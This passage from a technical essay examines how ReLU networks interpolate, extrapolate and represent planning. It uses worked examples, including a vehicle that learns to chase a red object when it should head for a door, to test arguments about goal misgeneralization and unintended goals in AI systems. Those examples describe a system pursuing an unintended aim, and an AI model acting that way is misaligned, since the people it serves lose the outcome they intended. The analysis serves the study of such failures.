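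As the number of inputs grows, the training examples can't stay dense. Rocha and colleagues estimate that keeping the error below ε takes on the order of ε to the power −d/2 linear pieces for d inputs. An error of 0.01 would take about 100 pieces with two inputs and 10 billion with ten.

### Inside and outside the convex hull

In many dimensions, interpolation usually means predicting at a point inside the convex hull of the training inputs. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of those inputs, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. In one dimension it is the interval from the smallest training input to the largest, and in two it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

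Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new input almost never lies in the convex hull of the training examples. They cite a theorem that, for points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball, in the limit of large d, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of N earlier points if N is less than 2^(d/2)/d. This threshold is about 10¹³ points for 100 dimensions and about 10¹¹⁵ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. MNIST has 60,000 training images.

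A point is outside the convex hull of the training data exactly when some weighted sum of its coordinates is larger than the same sum for every training point. With more coordinates there are more sums to try, and a new point will usually exceed every training point on at least one of them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives a related reason, which is that volume in high dimensions concentrates near the boundary. In a 784-dimensional ball, 99.96% of the volume lies within the outermost 1% of the radius.

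Images are not random points in a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested real ones. In three standard collections, the share of test images inside the training hull fell exponentially as they included more pixels, and it became negligible long before they reached the full image. They then replaced the pixels with 512 features computed by ResNet18, a trained image classifier, and used small random subsets of those features:

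| Images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95% in hull | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR photographs | 92% in hull | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet photographs | 90% in hull | 26% | 1% |

Yet classifiers work well on test images outside the convex hull of their training data. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether an image lies inside or outside the hull is a poor indicator of whether a network will generalize.

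Chollet and Watson's version of the interpolation argument is compatible with this result because they locate interpolation on a curved manifold instead of in the hull. Suppose the training inputs are 12 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, so their hull is a 12-sided polygon. A new point on the circle, halfway between two neighbors, is between them along the circle but lies 0.034 outside the polygon. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) accordingly treats most predictions as both extrapolation from the hull and something close to interpolation on the manifold. *Over-parameterization* (2022) similarly reports that test images fall outside the hull by a significant but limited distance.

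But the claim that a network interpolates along the manifold assumes that training has found the right manifold, which the examples alone can't guarantee. Twelve points don't determine a circle, for example, since a polygon or a wavy loop could also pass through them.

The training examples provide no information about some directions in input space. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) uses "hyperpolation" for inputs outside even the flat space that the training inputs span. In MNIST, the corner pixels are black in every training image, so an image with a white corner lies outside that space. If black is 0, the gradient for every weight attached to a corner pixel is also 0, and these weights keep their random starting values unless weight decay shrinks them. The network's response to a white corner therefore depends on those random values.

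A more recent form of the interpolation argument replaces the hull with a measure of similarity, under which two inputs are similar if small changes to the network's weights affect the outputs for both in similar ways. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) uses this measure to explain how well a network trained on handwritten digits recognized printed ones. The network recognized 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 fairly well and 6, 7 and 9 poorly, and its accuracy was higher where the printed and handwritten digits were more similar in this sense. This supports the claim that networks interpolate, but the similarity can't be computed from the dataset alone because it depends on the weights and how they changed during training.

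### Which functions are simple for a network

When many functions fit the training examples, much evidence suggests that training tends toward the simplest. For example, Gamba and colleagues found that very wide networks bend less between examples. Sahs and colleagues left gaps in the training data of networks with one input and found that wider networks learned smoother functions across the gaps. Larger random variation in the starting weights made the functions rougher there.

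A function that is simple for a person to describe may not be simple for a ReLU network. Holmes (2023), in *Points of non-linearity of functions generated by random neural networks*, considers a sawtooth, which rises and falls at regular intervals forever. A person can describe it in one line, but a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer needs a separate kink for every corner.

Holmes calculated where the kinks fall in such networks when the weights are random. If each input weight and bias comes uniformly from the same symmetric interval, on average half of the kinks lie between −1 and 1, and kinks quickly become rarer farther out. If the input weights instead come from a ball, with the biases still uniform, a network with w units has about √(2w/π) kinks between −1 and 1. With 100 units, the first method gives an average of 50 kinks there and the second about eight. Neither method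 produces the evenly spaced kinks of a long sawtooth. Holmes did not train these networks. Applying the results to trained networks relies on the hypothesis that gradient descent behaves roughly like drawing random weights until some fit the data.

Sahs and colleagues found the same difficulty in trained networks. With the usual starting weights, networks fitted a sine wave badly away from zero, largely because the kinks began near zero and could not move far. Spreading the kinks evenly over the training range at the start cut the average test loss on the sine wave from 4.10 to 2.28, but made almost no difference on a parabola.

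The rule with the shortest description in English may be harder for a network to implement than one that looks arbitrary to a person, so a person trying to guess what the network learned can easily guess wrong.

The one-dimensional results also need changes when there are many inputs. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) derives the corresponding penalty for any number of inputs, but it is much more complicated than a total change of slope. Without weight decay, gradient descent can also settle on poor fits. In experiments reported in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025), the benefit of additional examples shrank quickly as the number of inputs grew. With five inputs, the error fell roughly as the number of examples to the power −0.1, so ten times as much data would reduce it by only about a fifth. With ten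 inputs and noisy data, each unit was on for only a tiny fraction of the examples but kept large weights, a pattern the paper calls neural shattering.

### Equal scores, different behavior

Engineers usually judge a network by its score on held-out examples from the training distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, point out that one training procedure can produce many networks that score equally well on held-out examples but behave differently once people use them. They call this underspecification. The networks may differ only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites several earlier studies which found that such networks, despite nearly equal accuracy,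 give different outputs for some individual inputs and generalize differently to out-of-distribution inputs.

Language models trained from different random seeds disagree more where they have less relevant training data. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of such models. The models began with nearly uniform probabilities, quickly became more alike, then diverged sharply. Later in training, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smaller ones never did. Models came to agree faster and more reliably on frequent tokens and grammatical words such as "the" than on rare tokens and content words.

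*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three language models that differed only in their seeds, testing whether each preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. The models agreed closely on most kinds of test. They tended to be less accurate on the few where they disagreed more, scoring around 75% in two examples, where guessing would give 50%.

Betker's claim that models trained on the same data converge is partly right, because large models do become more alike where examples are plentiful. But people who worry about unintended goals ask about unusual situations, where examples are scarce and two networks with the same score are most likely to differ.

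### "The model is the dataset"

Neither the training data nor piecewise linearity limits what a ReLU network can output at a new input. If a ReLU network fits its training examples, we can add one of the bumps that made up the lookup-table network at the new input, making it too narrow to reach any example. The network then fits the examples exactly as well as before, and the bump's height can give the new input any output. Betker also claimed that the dataset alone determines behavior, which this construction shows is false.

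A preference for small weights makes such a bump unlikely. With one input, a bump of height 1 that falls to zero at a distance of 0.01 on either side changes the slope by 100, 200 and 100 at its three kinks. These changes total 400, compared with 2 for either fit of the four points. But this preference comes from the training method. The functions Sahs and colleagues obtained with different values of α were all piecewise linear, but some nearly joined the data points with straight lines while others followed a cubic spline.

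Davis's position is more careful than his slogan, since he also attributes generalization to simpler functions in a large family. The interpolation argument works when someone knows the data and the implicit bias well enough to combine them, as Hanin could for one input. Nobody has a comparable description of the bias for a large language model. In the maze with red doors, a person who noticed the ambiguity in the training data could add blue doors to resolve it. Without those doors, nobody could tell from the data which rule the network had learned.

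## What a trained network does far from its training examples

A plain ReLU network only extends its outermost affine pieces to inputs well outside the range of its training examples. According to the extrapolation argument, this is why a network loses its competence there. But the extended pieces sometimes give correct outputs, and many networks in use behave differently.

### The last region on a ray

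As t grows from zero, the points tx, where x is a fixed direction, trace a ray outward from the origin. Because there are finitely many activation regions and each is convex, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the network applies a single affine map.

Hein and colleagues derive their theorem about confidence from this fact. In the last region, the score for class k is

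fₖ(tx) = t(vₖ · x) + aₖ,

where vₖ is the k-th row of the matrix V and aₖ is the k-th entry of the vector a. After the softmax, the probability of class k is

1 / (1 + Σ exp(t(vₗ − vₖ) · x + aₗ − aₖ)),

where the sum runs over all other classes l. Let k be the class whose score rises fastest, so that vₖ · x is larger than vₗ · x for every other class. As t grows, every exponent falls without limit, every exponential approaches zero, and the probability of class k approaches 1.

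The proof requires one class's score to rise faster than all the others. If no two rows of V are identical, ties occur only in a set of directions with zero volume, so the theorem covers almost every direction. Suppose three classes have the scores 2t, 1.5t + 3 and −t. At t = 10 the network gives the first class a probability of 88%, and at t = 20 it gives 99.9%. If all scores are divided by a constant, a common way to make classifiers less confident, the probability still approaches 100% but does so at larger values of t.

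Not every classifier behaves this way. Hein and colleagues also analyze radial basis function networks, which add up bumps centered on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so all classes receive nearly equal probabilities.

High confidence far from the training data can be justified. A network that sorts numbers into positive and negative should have high confidence that a million is positive, even if it trained only on numbers between −1 and 1. But a ReLU classifier's confidence becomes just as high when its answer is wrong or the input is meaningless, so it can't be used to detect these cases.

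### Straight lines soon after the data ends

Having finitely many regions guarantees a straight line eventually, but the last kink could lie a million times farther out than the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that trained networks straighten out much sooner. They proved this for networks with one hidden layer in an idealized setting, with infinitely many units and infinitely small training steps. In that setting, the trained network's expected prediction is a weighted sum over the training inputs xᵢ:

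f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

The function K, the neural tangent kernel, measures the similarity of x and xᵢ by comparing how small changes to the weights affect their outputs. The constants cᵢ depend on K and the training data. As x moves outward along a ray, each K(x, xᵢ) approaches a straight line, so the sum does too. To bring the slope within ε of its final value, x must travel a distance proportional to 1/ε.

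Xu and colleagues then trained finite networks of various depths and widths and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots, none of which is close to linear along a ray. With suitable training settings, they did extrapolate |x₁| + … + |x_d|, which is linear along every ray from the origin.

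Rocha and colleagues trained networks on x² between −3 and 3, a simple case where extrapolation fails. The slope of x² at x = 3 is 6, so a ReLU network that fits well there continues at roughly 6x − 9, and its error is about (x − 3)². This line gives 15 instead of 16 at x = 4, and 1,191 instead of 40,000 at x = 200.

Networks with smooth units can also keep growing far from their training examples. Rocha and colleagues found that their GELU network grew on both sides, returning about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200. GELU, which many transformers use, is nearly zero for large negative inputs and nearly linear for large positive ones, so each unit grows on only one side. Of the network's 64 units, 34 had positive input weights and produced the straight line on the right, with a slope of 5.50. The other 30 had negative input weights and produced the line on the left, with a slope of −5.93.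 Even two units can produce growth on both sides, because GELU(x) + GELU(−x) is close to |x| when x is far from zero.

Sigmoid units level off in both directions, and a network of them did too. Its outputs approached about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the largest value in its training data was 9. All three networks fitted x² almost perfectly between −3 and 3, and the type of unit determined how they extrapolated outside that range.

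### When a straight continuation is right

If the true function is piecewise linear, extending the last piece can give the correct answer at any distance. Rocha and colleagues give the example of |x|. A ReLU network trained on an interval around zero learns the kink and part of the line on each side, and then extrapolates with essentially no error.

Every kink must also show up in the training data. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with 50 teeth exactly, but if trained on only three, it has no information about the other 47. Rocha and colleagues call these two requirements representability and observability.

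With several inputs, the examples must also cover enough directions. Xu and colleagues proved that in their idealized setting a network learns a linear function exactly, everywhere, from only 2d well-chosen examples, where d is the number of inputs. For two inputs, the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) are enough. A random sample also works if it is large enough and comes from a distribution that covers every direction from the origin. Real networks extrapolated much worse when one input was constant or always positive during training. Xu and colleagues connect this with misleading correlations, where some combinations of features are missing from the data, as when every camel in a photo collection appears in a desert.

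The same gap can produce an unintended aim. Suppose a vehicle moves along a line and receives its position p, the position d of a door, and the position r of a red object. The trainer wants it to move toward the door at velocity d − p, but in every training example the door is the red object, so d = r. An affine model fits these examples perfectly if its weight on p is −1 and its weights on d and r add up to 1. Gradient descent that starts from zero weights finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gives d and r a weight of ½ each. When the door and the red object are apart, the vehicle drives to the midpoint between them.

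If the sensor reports the red object's position in units one-tenth as long, the third input becomes 10r. The smallest weights are then 1/101 on d and 10/101 on 10r, and the velocity is about 0.01d + 0.99r − p. The vehicle drives almost exactly to the red object from any starting point, however far outside the training range. This behavior fits the definition of goal misgeneralization, and a single affine map produces it. The extrapolation argument is therefore not valid in general, because an affine function can still direct movement toward a target at any distance.

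### Normalized networks level off

Layer normalization subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. This gives a vector with n entries a length of about √n, however long it was before. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that the later layers, including the final scores, therefore stay bounded. The gaps between scores can't grow without limit, so the theorem about confidence no longer applies. Batch normalization keeps the scores bounded on the training data but not on inputs far outside it.

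RMSNorm, the version of normalization common in language models, sends the pair (x, 1) to a pair whose first entry is √2 · x/√(x² + 1). As x grows, the input moves along a ray, but this entry is 1.407 at x = 10 and still only 1.414 at x = 1,000. The later layers receive nearly the same values for both inputs, so the output levels off instead of following a straight line.

For fixed weights, this bound is finite but could be enormous. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove that even with layer normalization, for any limit, some weights fit the training data perfectly but produce outputs beyond that limit. A useful guarantee therefore has to account for how training determines the weights.

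Ziomek and colleagues study infinitely wide networks that gradient descent trains to convergence. They prove that a single layer normalization anywhere in such a network keeps its expected output, averaged over random starting weights, bounded for every input. The proof uses the same weighted sum of similarities as Xu and colleagues. In a ReLU network without normalization, the similarity K(x, xᵢ) can grow without limit as x moves away from the training examples, and some training sets make the expected output grow with it. Layer normalization prevents this by keeping K bounded. The bound on the output depends on the training data and the network's design.

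The same contrast appeared in real networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. In one experiment, networks learned to predict a structural property of proteins from nine physical and chemical measurements, training only on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square angstroms. On larger proteins, networks with layer normalization explained 50% of the variation and those without it explained 31%. On new proteins in the training size range, the figures were about 60% and 58%.

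Ziomek and colleagues caution that a bounded prediction may still be wrong. On a linear target, for instance, the unnormalized network continues the trend correctly, whereas the normalized one levels off. So with normalization we can no longer assume that a network extends its last affine piece, but normalization alone does not make its predictions accurate far from the data.

### Unfamiliar images within the normal range

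Many real inputs can't be moved far along a ray. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images. A language model's tokens come from a finite list, so a user can't multiply a word's vector by 200.

To measure how far outside the valid range pixel values would have to go, they multiplied all the values in random noise images by a growing factor until the classifier was 99.9% confident. They then reduced every value above the maximum to the maximum, which made the images valid again, and counted how many still received more than 95% confidence. They repeated the test on networks also trained to be unsure about noise and about the most misleading small changes to it.

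| Training images | Median factor, ordinary training | Confident after cutting back | Median factor, noise training | Confident after cutting back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.5 | 98.7% | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 0.0% |
| SVHN house numbers | 28.1 | 99.9% | 49.8 | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 8.1 | 99.9% | 45.3 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 9.9 | 99.8% | 9.9 | 0.0% |

The ordinary networks were therefore also overconfident about some meaningless images within the valid range. Noise training mostly fixed this for three of the four datasets, although the networks still became highly confident when the input was scaled by a large enough factor, as the theorem implies.

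Unfamiliar images that have not been scaled up tend to lower a network's confidence instead. The ordinary MNIST network had an average confidence of 99% on new digits, 82% on handwritten letters, 65% on pictures of clothing, 49% on gray photographs and 46% on noise. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found more generally that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions moved toward the best constant guess, the answer that would give the lowest training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier trained on ten equally common digits, this guess is a probability of 10% for each, and for a network trained to predict a number with squared error, it is the average training value.

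Kang and colleagues saw this on eight datasets with convolutional networks and a small transformer. The new inputs included noisy photographs, sketches of familiar objects, skin images from other countries and product reviews by other customers. To measure how unfamiliar a collection was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily the classifier told them apart, the closer the original network's predictions were to the constant guess. For the product reviews, they kept only new reviews that the network had misclassified, so that result is little evidence about unfamiliar reviews it classified correctly.

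A layer multiplies its incoming features φ by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b. Training inputs produce features that line up with the rows of W. If one row is (1, 0), the features (3, 0) give 3, but the equally large features (0, 3) give 0. Kang and colleagues found that as they rotated images of digits or added noise to photographs, the features lined up less well with the weights, and the product Wφ shrank from layer to layer. The biases then determined most of the output. When they replaced the features in a late layer with zeros, the biases alone produced something close to the best constant guess. The pattern appeared with and without normalization layers.

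Scaling an image up makes its features larger without necessarily reducing their alignment with the weights, so the scores can grow.

Predictions also don't drift toward the constant guess when inputs line up with the weights. When Kang and colleagues altered digits adversarially, the features became larger than for ordinary digits and the predictions moved away from the constant guess. Hein and colleagues likewise raised the MNIST network's confidence on noise from 46% to 100% by searching for misleading alterations. The effect can also occur unintentionally. When Kang and colleagues added speckles to photographs of faces, a network that estimated age predicted older ages. They suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

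Where the drift does occur, it supports the same conclusion as the extrapolation argument, but for a different reason, because an answer that ignores the input can't be tailored to an unfamiliar situation. The default answer can still be sensible. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each choice in an image-labeling task, which gave +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten classes, the average reward for naming any one class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best constant prediction favors declining. The network declined more often as the images became noisier, without any special training on unfamiliar images.

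### The exactness criterion

Rocha and colleagues published the strongest recent form of the extrapolation argument in September 2026. They claim that a system generalizes outside its training distribution only when it computes with a representation "structurally equivalent" to the mechanism that generated the data. Its parts and the ways they combine must match the mechanism's for every admissible input. A formula for squaring meets this condition, apart from rounding, but a chain of straight pieces does not, even if it follows x² to within a tiny error on the training range.

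The criterion applies to what a system uses to produce its answers, so gradient descent may still help find the right rule. One system that meets the criterion uses gradient descent to search for a logical program, then runs the program without the network. After training on integers from 0 to 6, its programs worked on integers of any size.

Some systems combine exact formulas with fitted components. Rocha and colleagues propose that a computed quantity is subject to the limits of every fitted component used to compute it. They tested this by training networks to predict 1/r² for points in the plane, where r is the distance from the origin. One group of networks received r from an exact formula and never saw the angle. Their error was 0.049 on familiar points and 0.046 at new angles, but 4.88 at new distances, where they had to extrapolate the function of r they had fitted. Ordinary networks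 had an error of 2.42 at those distances.

Approximation matters more when errors accumulate. If each of twenty stages adds an error of 0.0001 and doubles any error it receives, the total can reach about 105. This would be a serious problem for long plans or chains of reasoning. But if each stage halves the error it receives, the total stays below 0.0002. The vehicle in the earlier example halves its earlier errors in this way if it covers half the remaining distance at each step, because it measures its position again before every move.

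Rocha and colleagues state that their criterion is "not a theorem". They claim that errors grow without bound only for networks that predict unbounded numbers and have no normalization, and they accept the findings of Kang and colleagues for other networks. However, they say that a network that falls back to a constant guess has also failed to compute the true mechanism. They would be refuted if a fitted, fully differentiable network gave exact results on a mechanism that isn't piecewise linear, even when an adversary chooses the changes.

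The criterion does not show that a network is harmless or helpless outside its training data, for two reasons. The first is that competence rarely requires exactness. Rocha and colleagues write that high accuracy on new inputs would not refute their criterion, because it concerns what a system computes rather than how well it scores. But the score matters to someone worried about a system's actions. For example, the continuation 6x − 9 gives 15 at x = 4 and 21 at x = 5, where the true values are 16 and 25. Both values are wrong, but a system that only has to pick the larger one still picks correctly.

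The other gap is that a ReLU network can match any function on a finite set of inputs. If x can only be a whole number from 0 to 255, for example, a network can represent x² exactly. After training only on numbers up to 99, it may still get larger numbers wrong because the examples don't determine the function's values there. The same problem limits the interpolation argument.

### Distance in the input and novelty in the features

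An input can be numerically far from the training data and still pose a familiar problem. Rocha and colleagues show this with the function sin(x² + y²), using training points between 1 and 2.2 from the origin and test points between 2.2 and 4. The function repeats whenever x² + y² increases by 2π, so anyone who knows this can work out 56.3% of the test values from the training values. The test points where this works were farther from the training data on average (1.16) than the other test points (0.82). A search through formulas recovered the function and predicted the values at the first group of points almost perfectly. A group of six networks did about equally badly on both groups.

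A network can benefit from such structure if its features capture it. Xu and colleagues studied graph neural networks, which process points joined by links and repeatedly update each point using its neighbors. A classic method for finding shortest routes uses the update

new distance of u = minimum over neighbors v of (distance of v + length of the link from v to u).

If the designer builds the minimum into the network, the trained part only has to learn addition, which is linear. Such networks worked on graphs with sizes, structures and link lengths that they had not seen in training. When the designer used a sum over neighbors instead of a minimum, the trained part had to learn a nonlinear function, and the network extrapolated poorly. Taking a minimum is a piecewise linear operation, so the networks that extrapolated well were still piecewise linear.

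The choice of input features can have the same effect. Xu and colleagues trained networks to predict how objects move under gravity. The networks extrapolated badly to new masses and distances when given raw positions, but did better when given a precomputed term for the gravitational pull between each pair of objects. This term made the remaining task linear without adding information.

In these cases a person supplied the right structure, and Rocha and colleagues argue that almost all exactness in current networks arises this way. Xu and colleagues suggest that training on large amounts of unlabeled data can also produce features that place unfamiliar inputs among familiar ones. They say this may explain why language models that are first trained on large collections of text perform better on new kinds of text, but their theorems don't establish it. Some networks have also learned to solve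 mazes larger than any they were trained on.

Conversely, an input can be numerically close to the training data and still pose a new problem. Take a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. Raising every value by 0.1 moves the image a distance of about 39, but may change nothing that matters for the task. Repainting a door of 100 pixels from pure red to pure blue moves it only about 14, yet the training data in the maze example left open how the network would respond to a blue door. The network may recognize doors, walls and red objects well from training and move among them without trouble, but the door and the color red no longer occur together. This can happen well inside the range of ordinary images, where theorems about distant rays do not apply.

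## Planning and optimization written as piecewise linear functions

Xu and colleagues' networks could find shortest routes on unfamiliar graphs using only addition and a minimum. These two operations are enough to build a planner, so they provide a direct counterexample to the function-class argument. According to that argument, a piecewise linear function can't compare options because it applies a single affine map within each region. But the formula used earlier for the maximum, a + ReLU(b − a), already makes a comparison, because its unit is on exactly when b is larger than a. The minimum works the same way:

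min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

The activation pattern records the result of the comparison, and the affine map in each region is the computation that remains once that result is fixed.

### A shortest route with two ReLUs

Take a map with a start S, a destination T and two places A and B in between. Five one-way roads connect them, with lengths SA = 2, AT = 5, SB = 4, BT = 1 and AB = 1. The route S–A–T costs 7, S–B–T costs 5 and S–A–B–T costs 4. A network can find the lowest cost by computing the shortest distance to B and then the shortest distance to T:

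distance to B = min(SB, SA + AB) = 4 − ReLU(4 − 3) = 3

distance to T = min(SA + AT, distance to B + BT) = 7 − ReLU(7 − 4) = 4

The inputs are the five road lengths, and the same weights give the right answer for any other lengths.

Both units are on in this example. If the road AB gets longer and the other roads stay the same, the answer is 3 + AB until AB reaches 2, where S–A–B–T and S–B–T both have length 5. Past this region boundary, the first unit is off, the answer stays at 5, and the plan changes to S–B–T.

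The affine map in each region gives the plan. Where S–A–B–T is the best route, the matrix V has a 1 for each road to take (SA, AB and BT) and a 0 for the others (SB and AT). The function has three linear regions, one per route, but four activation regions, because when S–A–T is best, the first unit can be on or off without affecting the answer. A table of the linear regions would list every plan with the conditions that make it best, contrary to the function-class argument that such a table can't contain this information.

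The shortest-route method that Xu and colleagues' networks imitated, the Bellman-Ford algorithm, also works on large maps. After i rounds of updates, it gives, for each place, the length of the shortest route that uses at most i roads.

*Provably Good Solutions to the Knapsack Problem via Neural Networks* (Hertrich and Skutella, 2020) points out that each update uses only sums and minimums, so a ReLU network can compute it exactly. For n places, the number of units grows like n³ log n.

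Suppose there are 20 places, with a road from each to every other. About 17 quadrillion routes lead from one given place to another without visiting any place twice. Each is the shortest for some choice of road lengths, so the function that gives the length of the shortest route has at least that many linear regions. The network computes this length with about 7,000 comparisons because it compares partial routes and drops the longer ones early. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' description of an optimizer fairly well, since the network compares possible plans by their length, which it computes explicitly.

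### Planning under uncertainty

A planner often doesn't know the true state of the world and has to work with the probabilities of the possible states. Smallwood and Sondik (1973) studied this problem in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, using machine maintenance as an example. They proved that with a finite number of decisions left, the best achievable expected payoff is a convex piecewise linear function of those probabilities.

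A simple version with invented numbers shows why. A machine is broken with probability q, and an inspection costs 3:

| Plan | Payoff if working | Payoff if broken | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the machine | 10 | −10 | 10 − 20q |
| Inspect, then run or replace | 7 | −1 | 7 − 8q |
| Replace the machine | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The expected payoff of each plan is a straight line in q, and the best payoff is the highest of the three lines. Running the machine is best when q is below 0.25, inspecting it is best from there to 0.625, and replacing it is best above that. Two ReLUs compute the best payoff exactly:

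10 − 20q + 12 ReLU(q − 0.25) + 8 ReLU(q − 0.625)

The middle piece corresponds to a plan that gathers information before acting, which seems a rather agent-like thing to do.

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) explain the general case with policy trees. A policy tree specifies an action to take now, then another action for each observation that might follow, and so on until the last step. If a tree p is worth V_p(s) when the true state is s, its expected value under the probabilities b(s) is

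Σₛ b(s) V_p(s),

which is linear in b. There are finitely many trees, so the best value is a maximum of finitely many linear functions. Within each region of probabilities, one complete tree is best. The system can then simply follow the tree from one observation to the next, without working out new probabilities along the way.

The number of trees grows fast with the number of steps. With three actions and two possible observations, there are 3 trees for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. An algorithm can usually discard most of them, because each is worse than some other tree whatever the probabilities are.

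### Linear programs and control laws

Economists and engineers often write planning problems as linear programs, in which the task is to find a list of numbers z that minimizes a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. For example, a factory manager might choose how much of each product to make with limited materials. Hempel, Goulart and Lygeros (2013), in *Every Continuous Piecewise Affine Function Can Be Obtained by Solving a Parametric Linear Program*, recall the classical result that when the limits in these inequalities depend linearly on some parameters, the minimum of the weighted sum is a convex piecewise affine function of those parameters. The best z can also be a continuous piecewise affine function of them. At the optimum, some limits hold exactly, as when a material runs out. As long as the same limits hold exactly, z solves the same linear equations and changes at a constant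 rate as the parameters change. A new region begins when a different set of limits holds exactly.

In model predictive control, a controller uses a model of a machine to predict the results of possible control sequences over the next N steps. It carries out the first step of the best sequence, then plans again from the new state. Bemporad and colleagues (2000) showed in *Explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming* that for a linear model with linear limits and a quadratic cost, the control law is continuous and piecewise linear. Engineers can therefore compute the law in advance, and the machine only has to evaluate a simple function while it runs.

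Suppose a cart at position x can move by u in one step, where u must lie between −1 and 1, and the controller minimizes (x + u)² + u². The first term penalizes distance from zero and the second penalizes effort. Without the limits on u, the best move is −x/2. With them, it is

u = 1 − ReLU(x/2 + 1) + ReLU(x/2 − 1),

which equals −x/2 when x is between −2 and 2 and stays at −1 or 1 outside that range. This is a complete policy for reaching a target, and it uses two ReLUs.

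The number of regions can grow exponentially with the planning horizon. Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, prove that ReLU networks can still represent the control laws exactly, and they bound the required width and depth. Deep networks suit this task because extra layers can multiply the regions while adding little memory, as in the stacked tent map.

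An engineer solved the cart's optimization problem beforehand, so the cart's network only evaluates the solution and does not search. The shortest-route network compares candidate routes each time it runs. Both networks compute piecewise linear functions, so we can't tell from that whether a network is searching.

### Every piecewise linear function solves some optimization problem

The main result of Hempel and colleagues is a converse. They prove that any continuous piecewise affine function is a linear map of the solution to some linear program, with at most twice as many variables as the function has outputs. The tent map, for instance, just folds an interval, yet it is also z₁ + z₂ in the solution to this problem:

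minimize z₁ − z₂, subject to z₁ ≥ 0, z₁ ≥ 2x, z₂ ≤ 0 and z₂ ≤ 2 − 4x.

At the solution, z₁ takes its smallest possible value, 2 ReLU(x), and z₂ takes its largest possible value, −4 ReLU(x − 1/2). Their sum is the tent map.

You can't tell from the function alone how far ahead a controller plans, either. *Inverse parametric convex programming problems via convex liftings* (Nguyen, Olaru and colleagues, 2014) proves that for any controller of the linear kind described above, another controller that plans at most two steps ahead computes the same control law. The second controller has an artificial cost function and artificial limits that encode the results of the longer plan.

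These converses imply that every ReLU network's function can be written as an optimization problem, so writing it that way does not show that the network optimizes anything. We could similarly describe a bottle cap as having the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, though it does not optimize anything.

### How large the networks must be

Even beyond small examples, some planning problems need only moderately large neural networks. In *ReLU Neural Networks of Polynomial Size for Exact Maximum Flow Computation*, Hertrich and Sering (2021) consider how much liquid a system of pipes can carry from a source to a destination. For n junctions and m pipes, they construct a neural network with on the order of m²n² units that outputs how much should go through each pipe.

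Standard methods for maximizing the flow through a system of pipes repeatedly look for a route with spare capacity and send as much liquid along it as they can. If a pipe's capacity rises from zero to a tiny positive amount, such a method may pick an entirely different route, so its intermediate results jump. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it can't reproduce these jumps. Hertrich and Sering therefore designed a new method that uses only affine maps and maximums, with no "if" instructions.

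A ReLU network with on the order of n³ units can compute the cost of a minimum spanning tree, which is the cheapest set of roads that connects n places. Circuits that can only add and take minimums or maximums need exponentially many gates for this. ReLU networks can be smaller partly because their negative weights let them subtract.

Other problems, such as the knapsack problem, are harder. The task is to choose the items with the highest total profit that fit into a bag. Hertrich and Skutella's exact network processes one item at a time. For every possible profit level, it takes the minimum of two options, using the item or leaving it out. Its width grows with the square of the largest possible total profit. If P ≠ NP, no network of polynomial size can always find the exact answer. Networks can approximate it, but Hertrich and Skutella's construction needs a width on the order of a million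 units to guarantee 90% of the best profit with ten items. Their exact network for the shortest round trip through n cities grows like n²2ⁿ log n.

For some problems that ordinary algorithms solve quickly, such as assigning workers to jobs to maximize total output, nobody knows whether networks of moderate size can solve them. Hertrich and Loho (2024), in *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations*, proved that certain restricted networks, such as those that can only compute convex functions, need exponential size for a more general pairing problem, but their proof does not cover ordinary ReLU networks.

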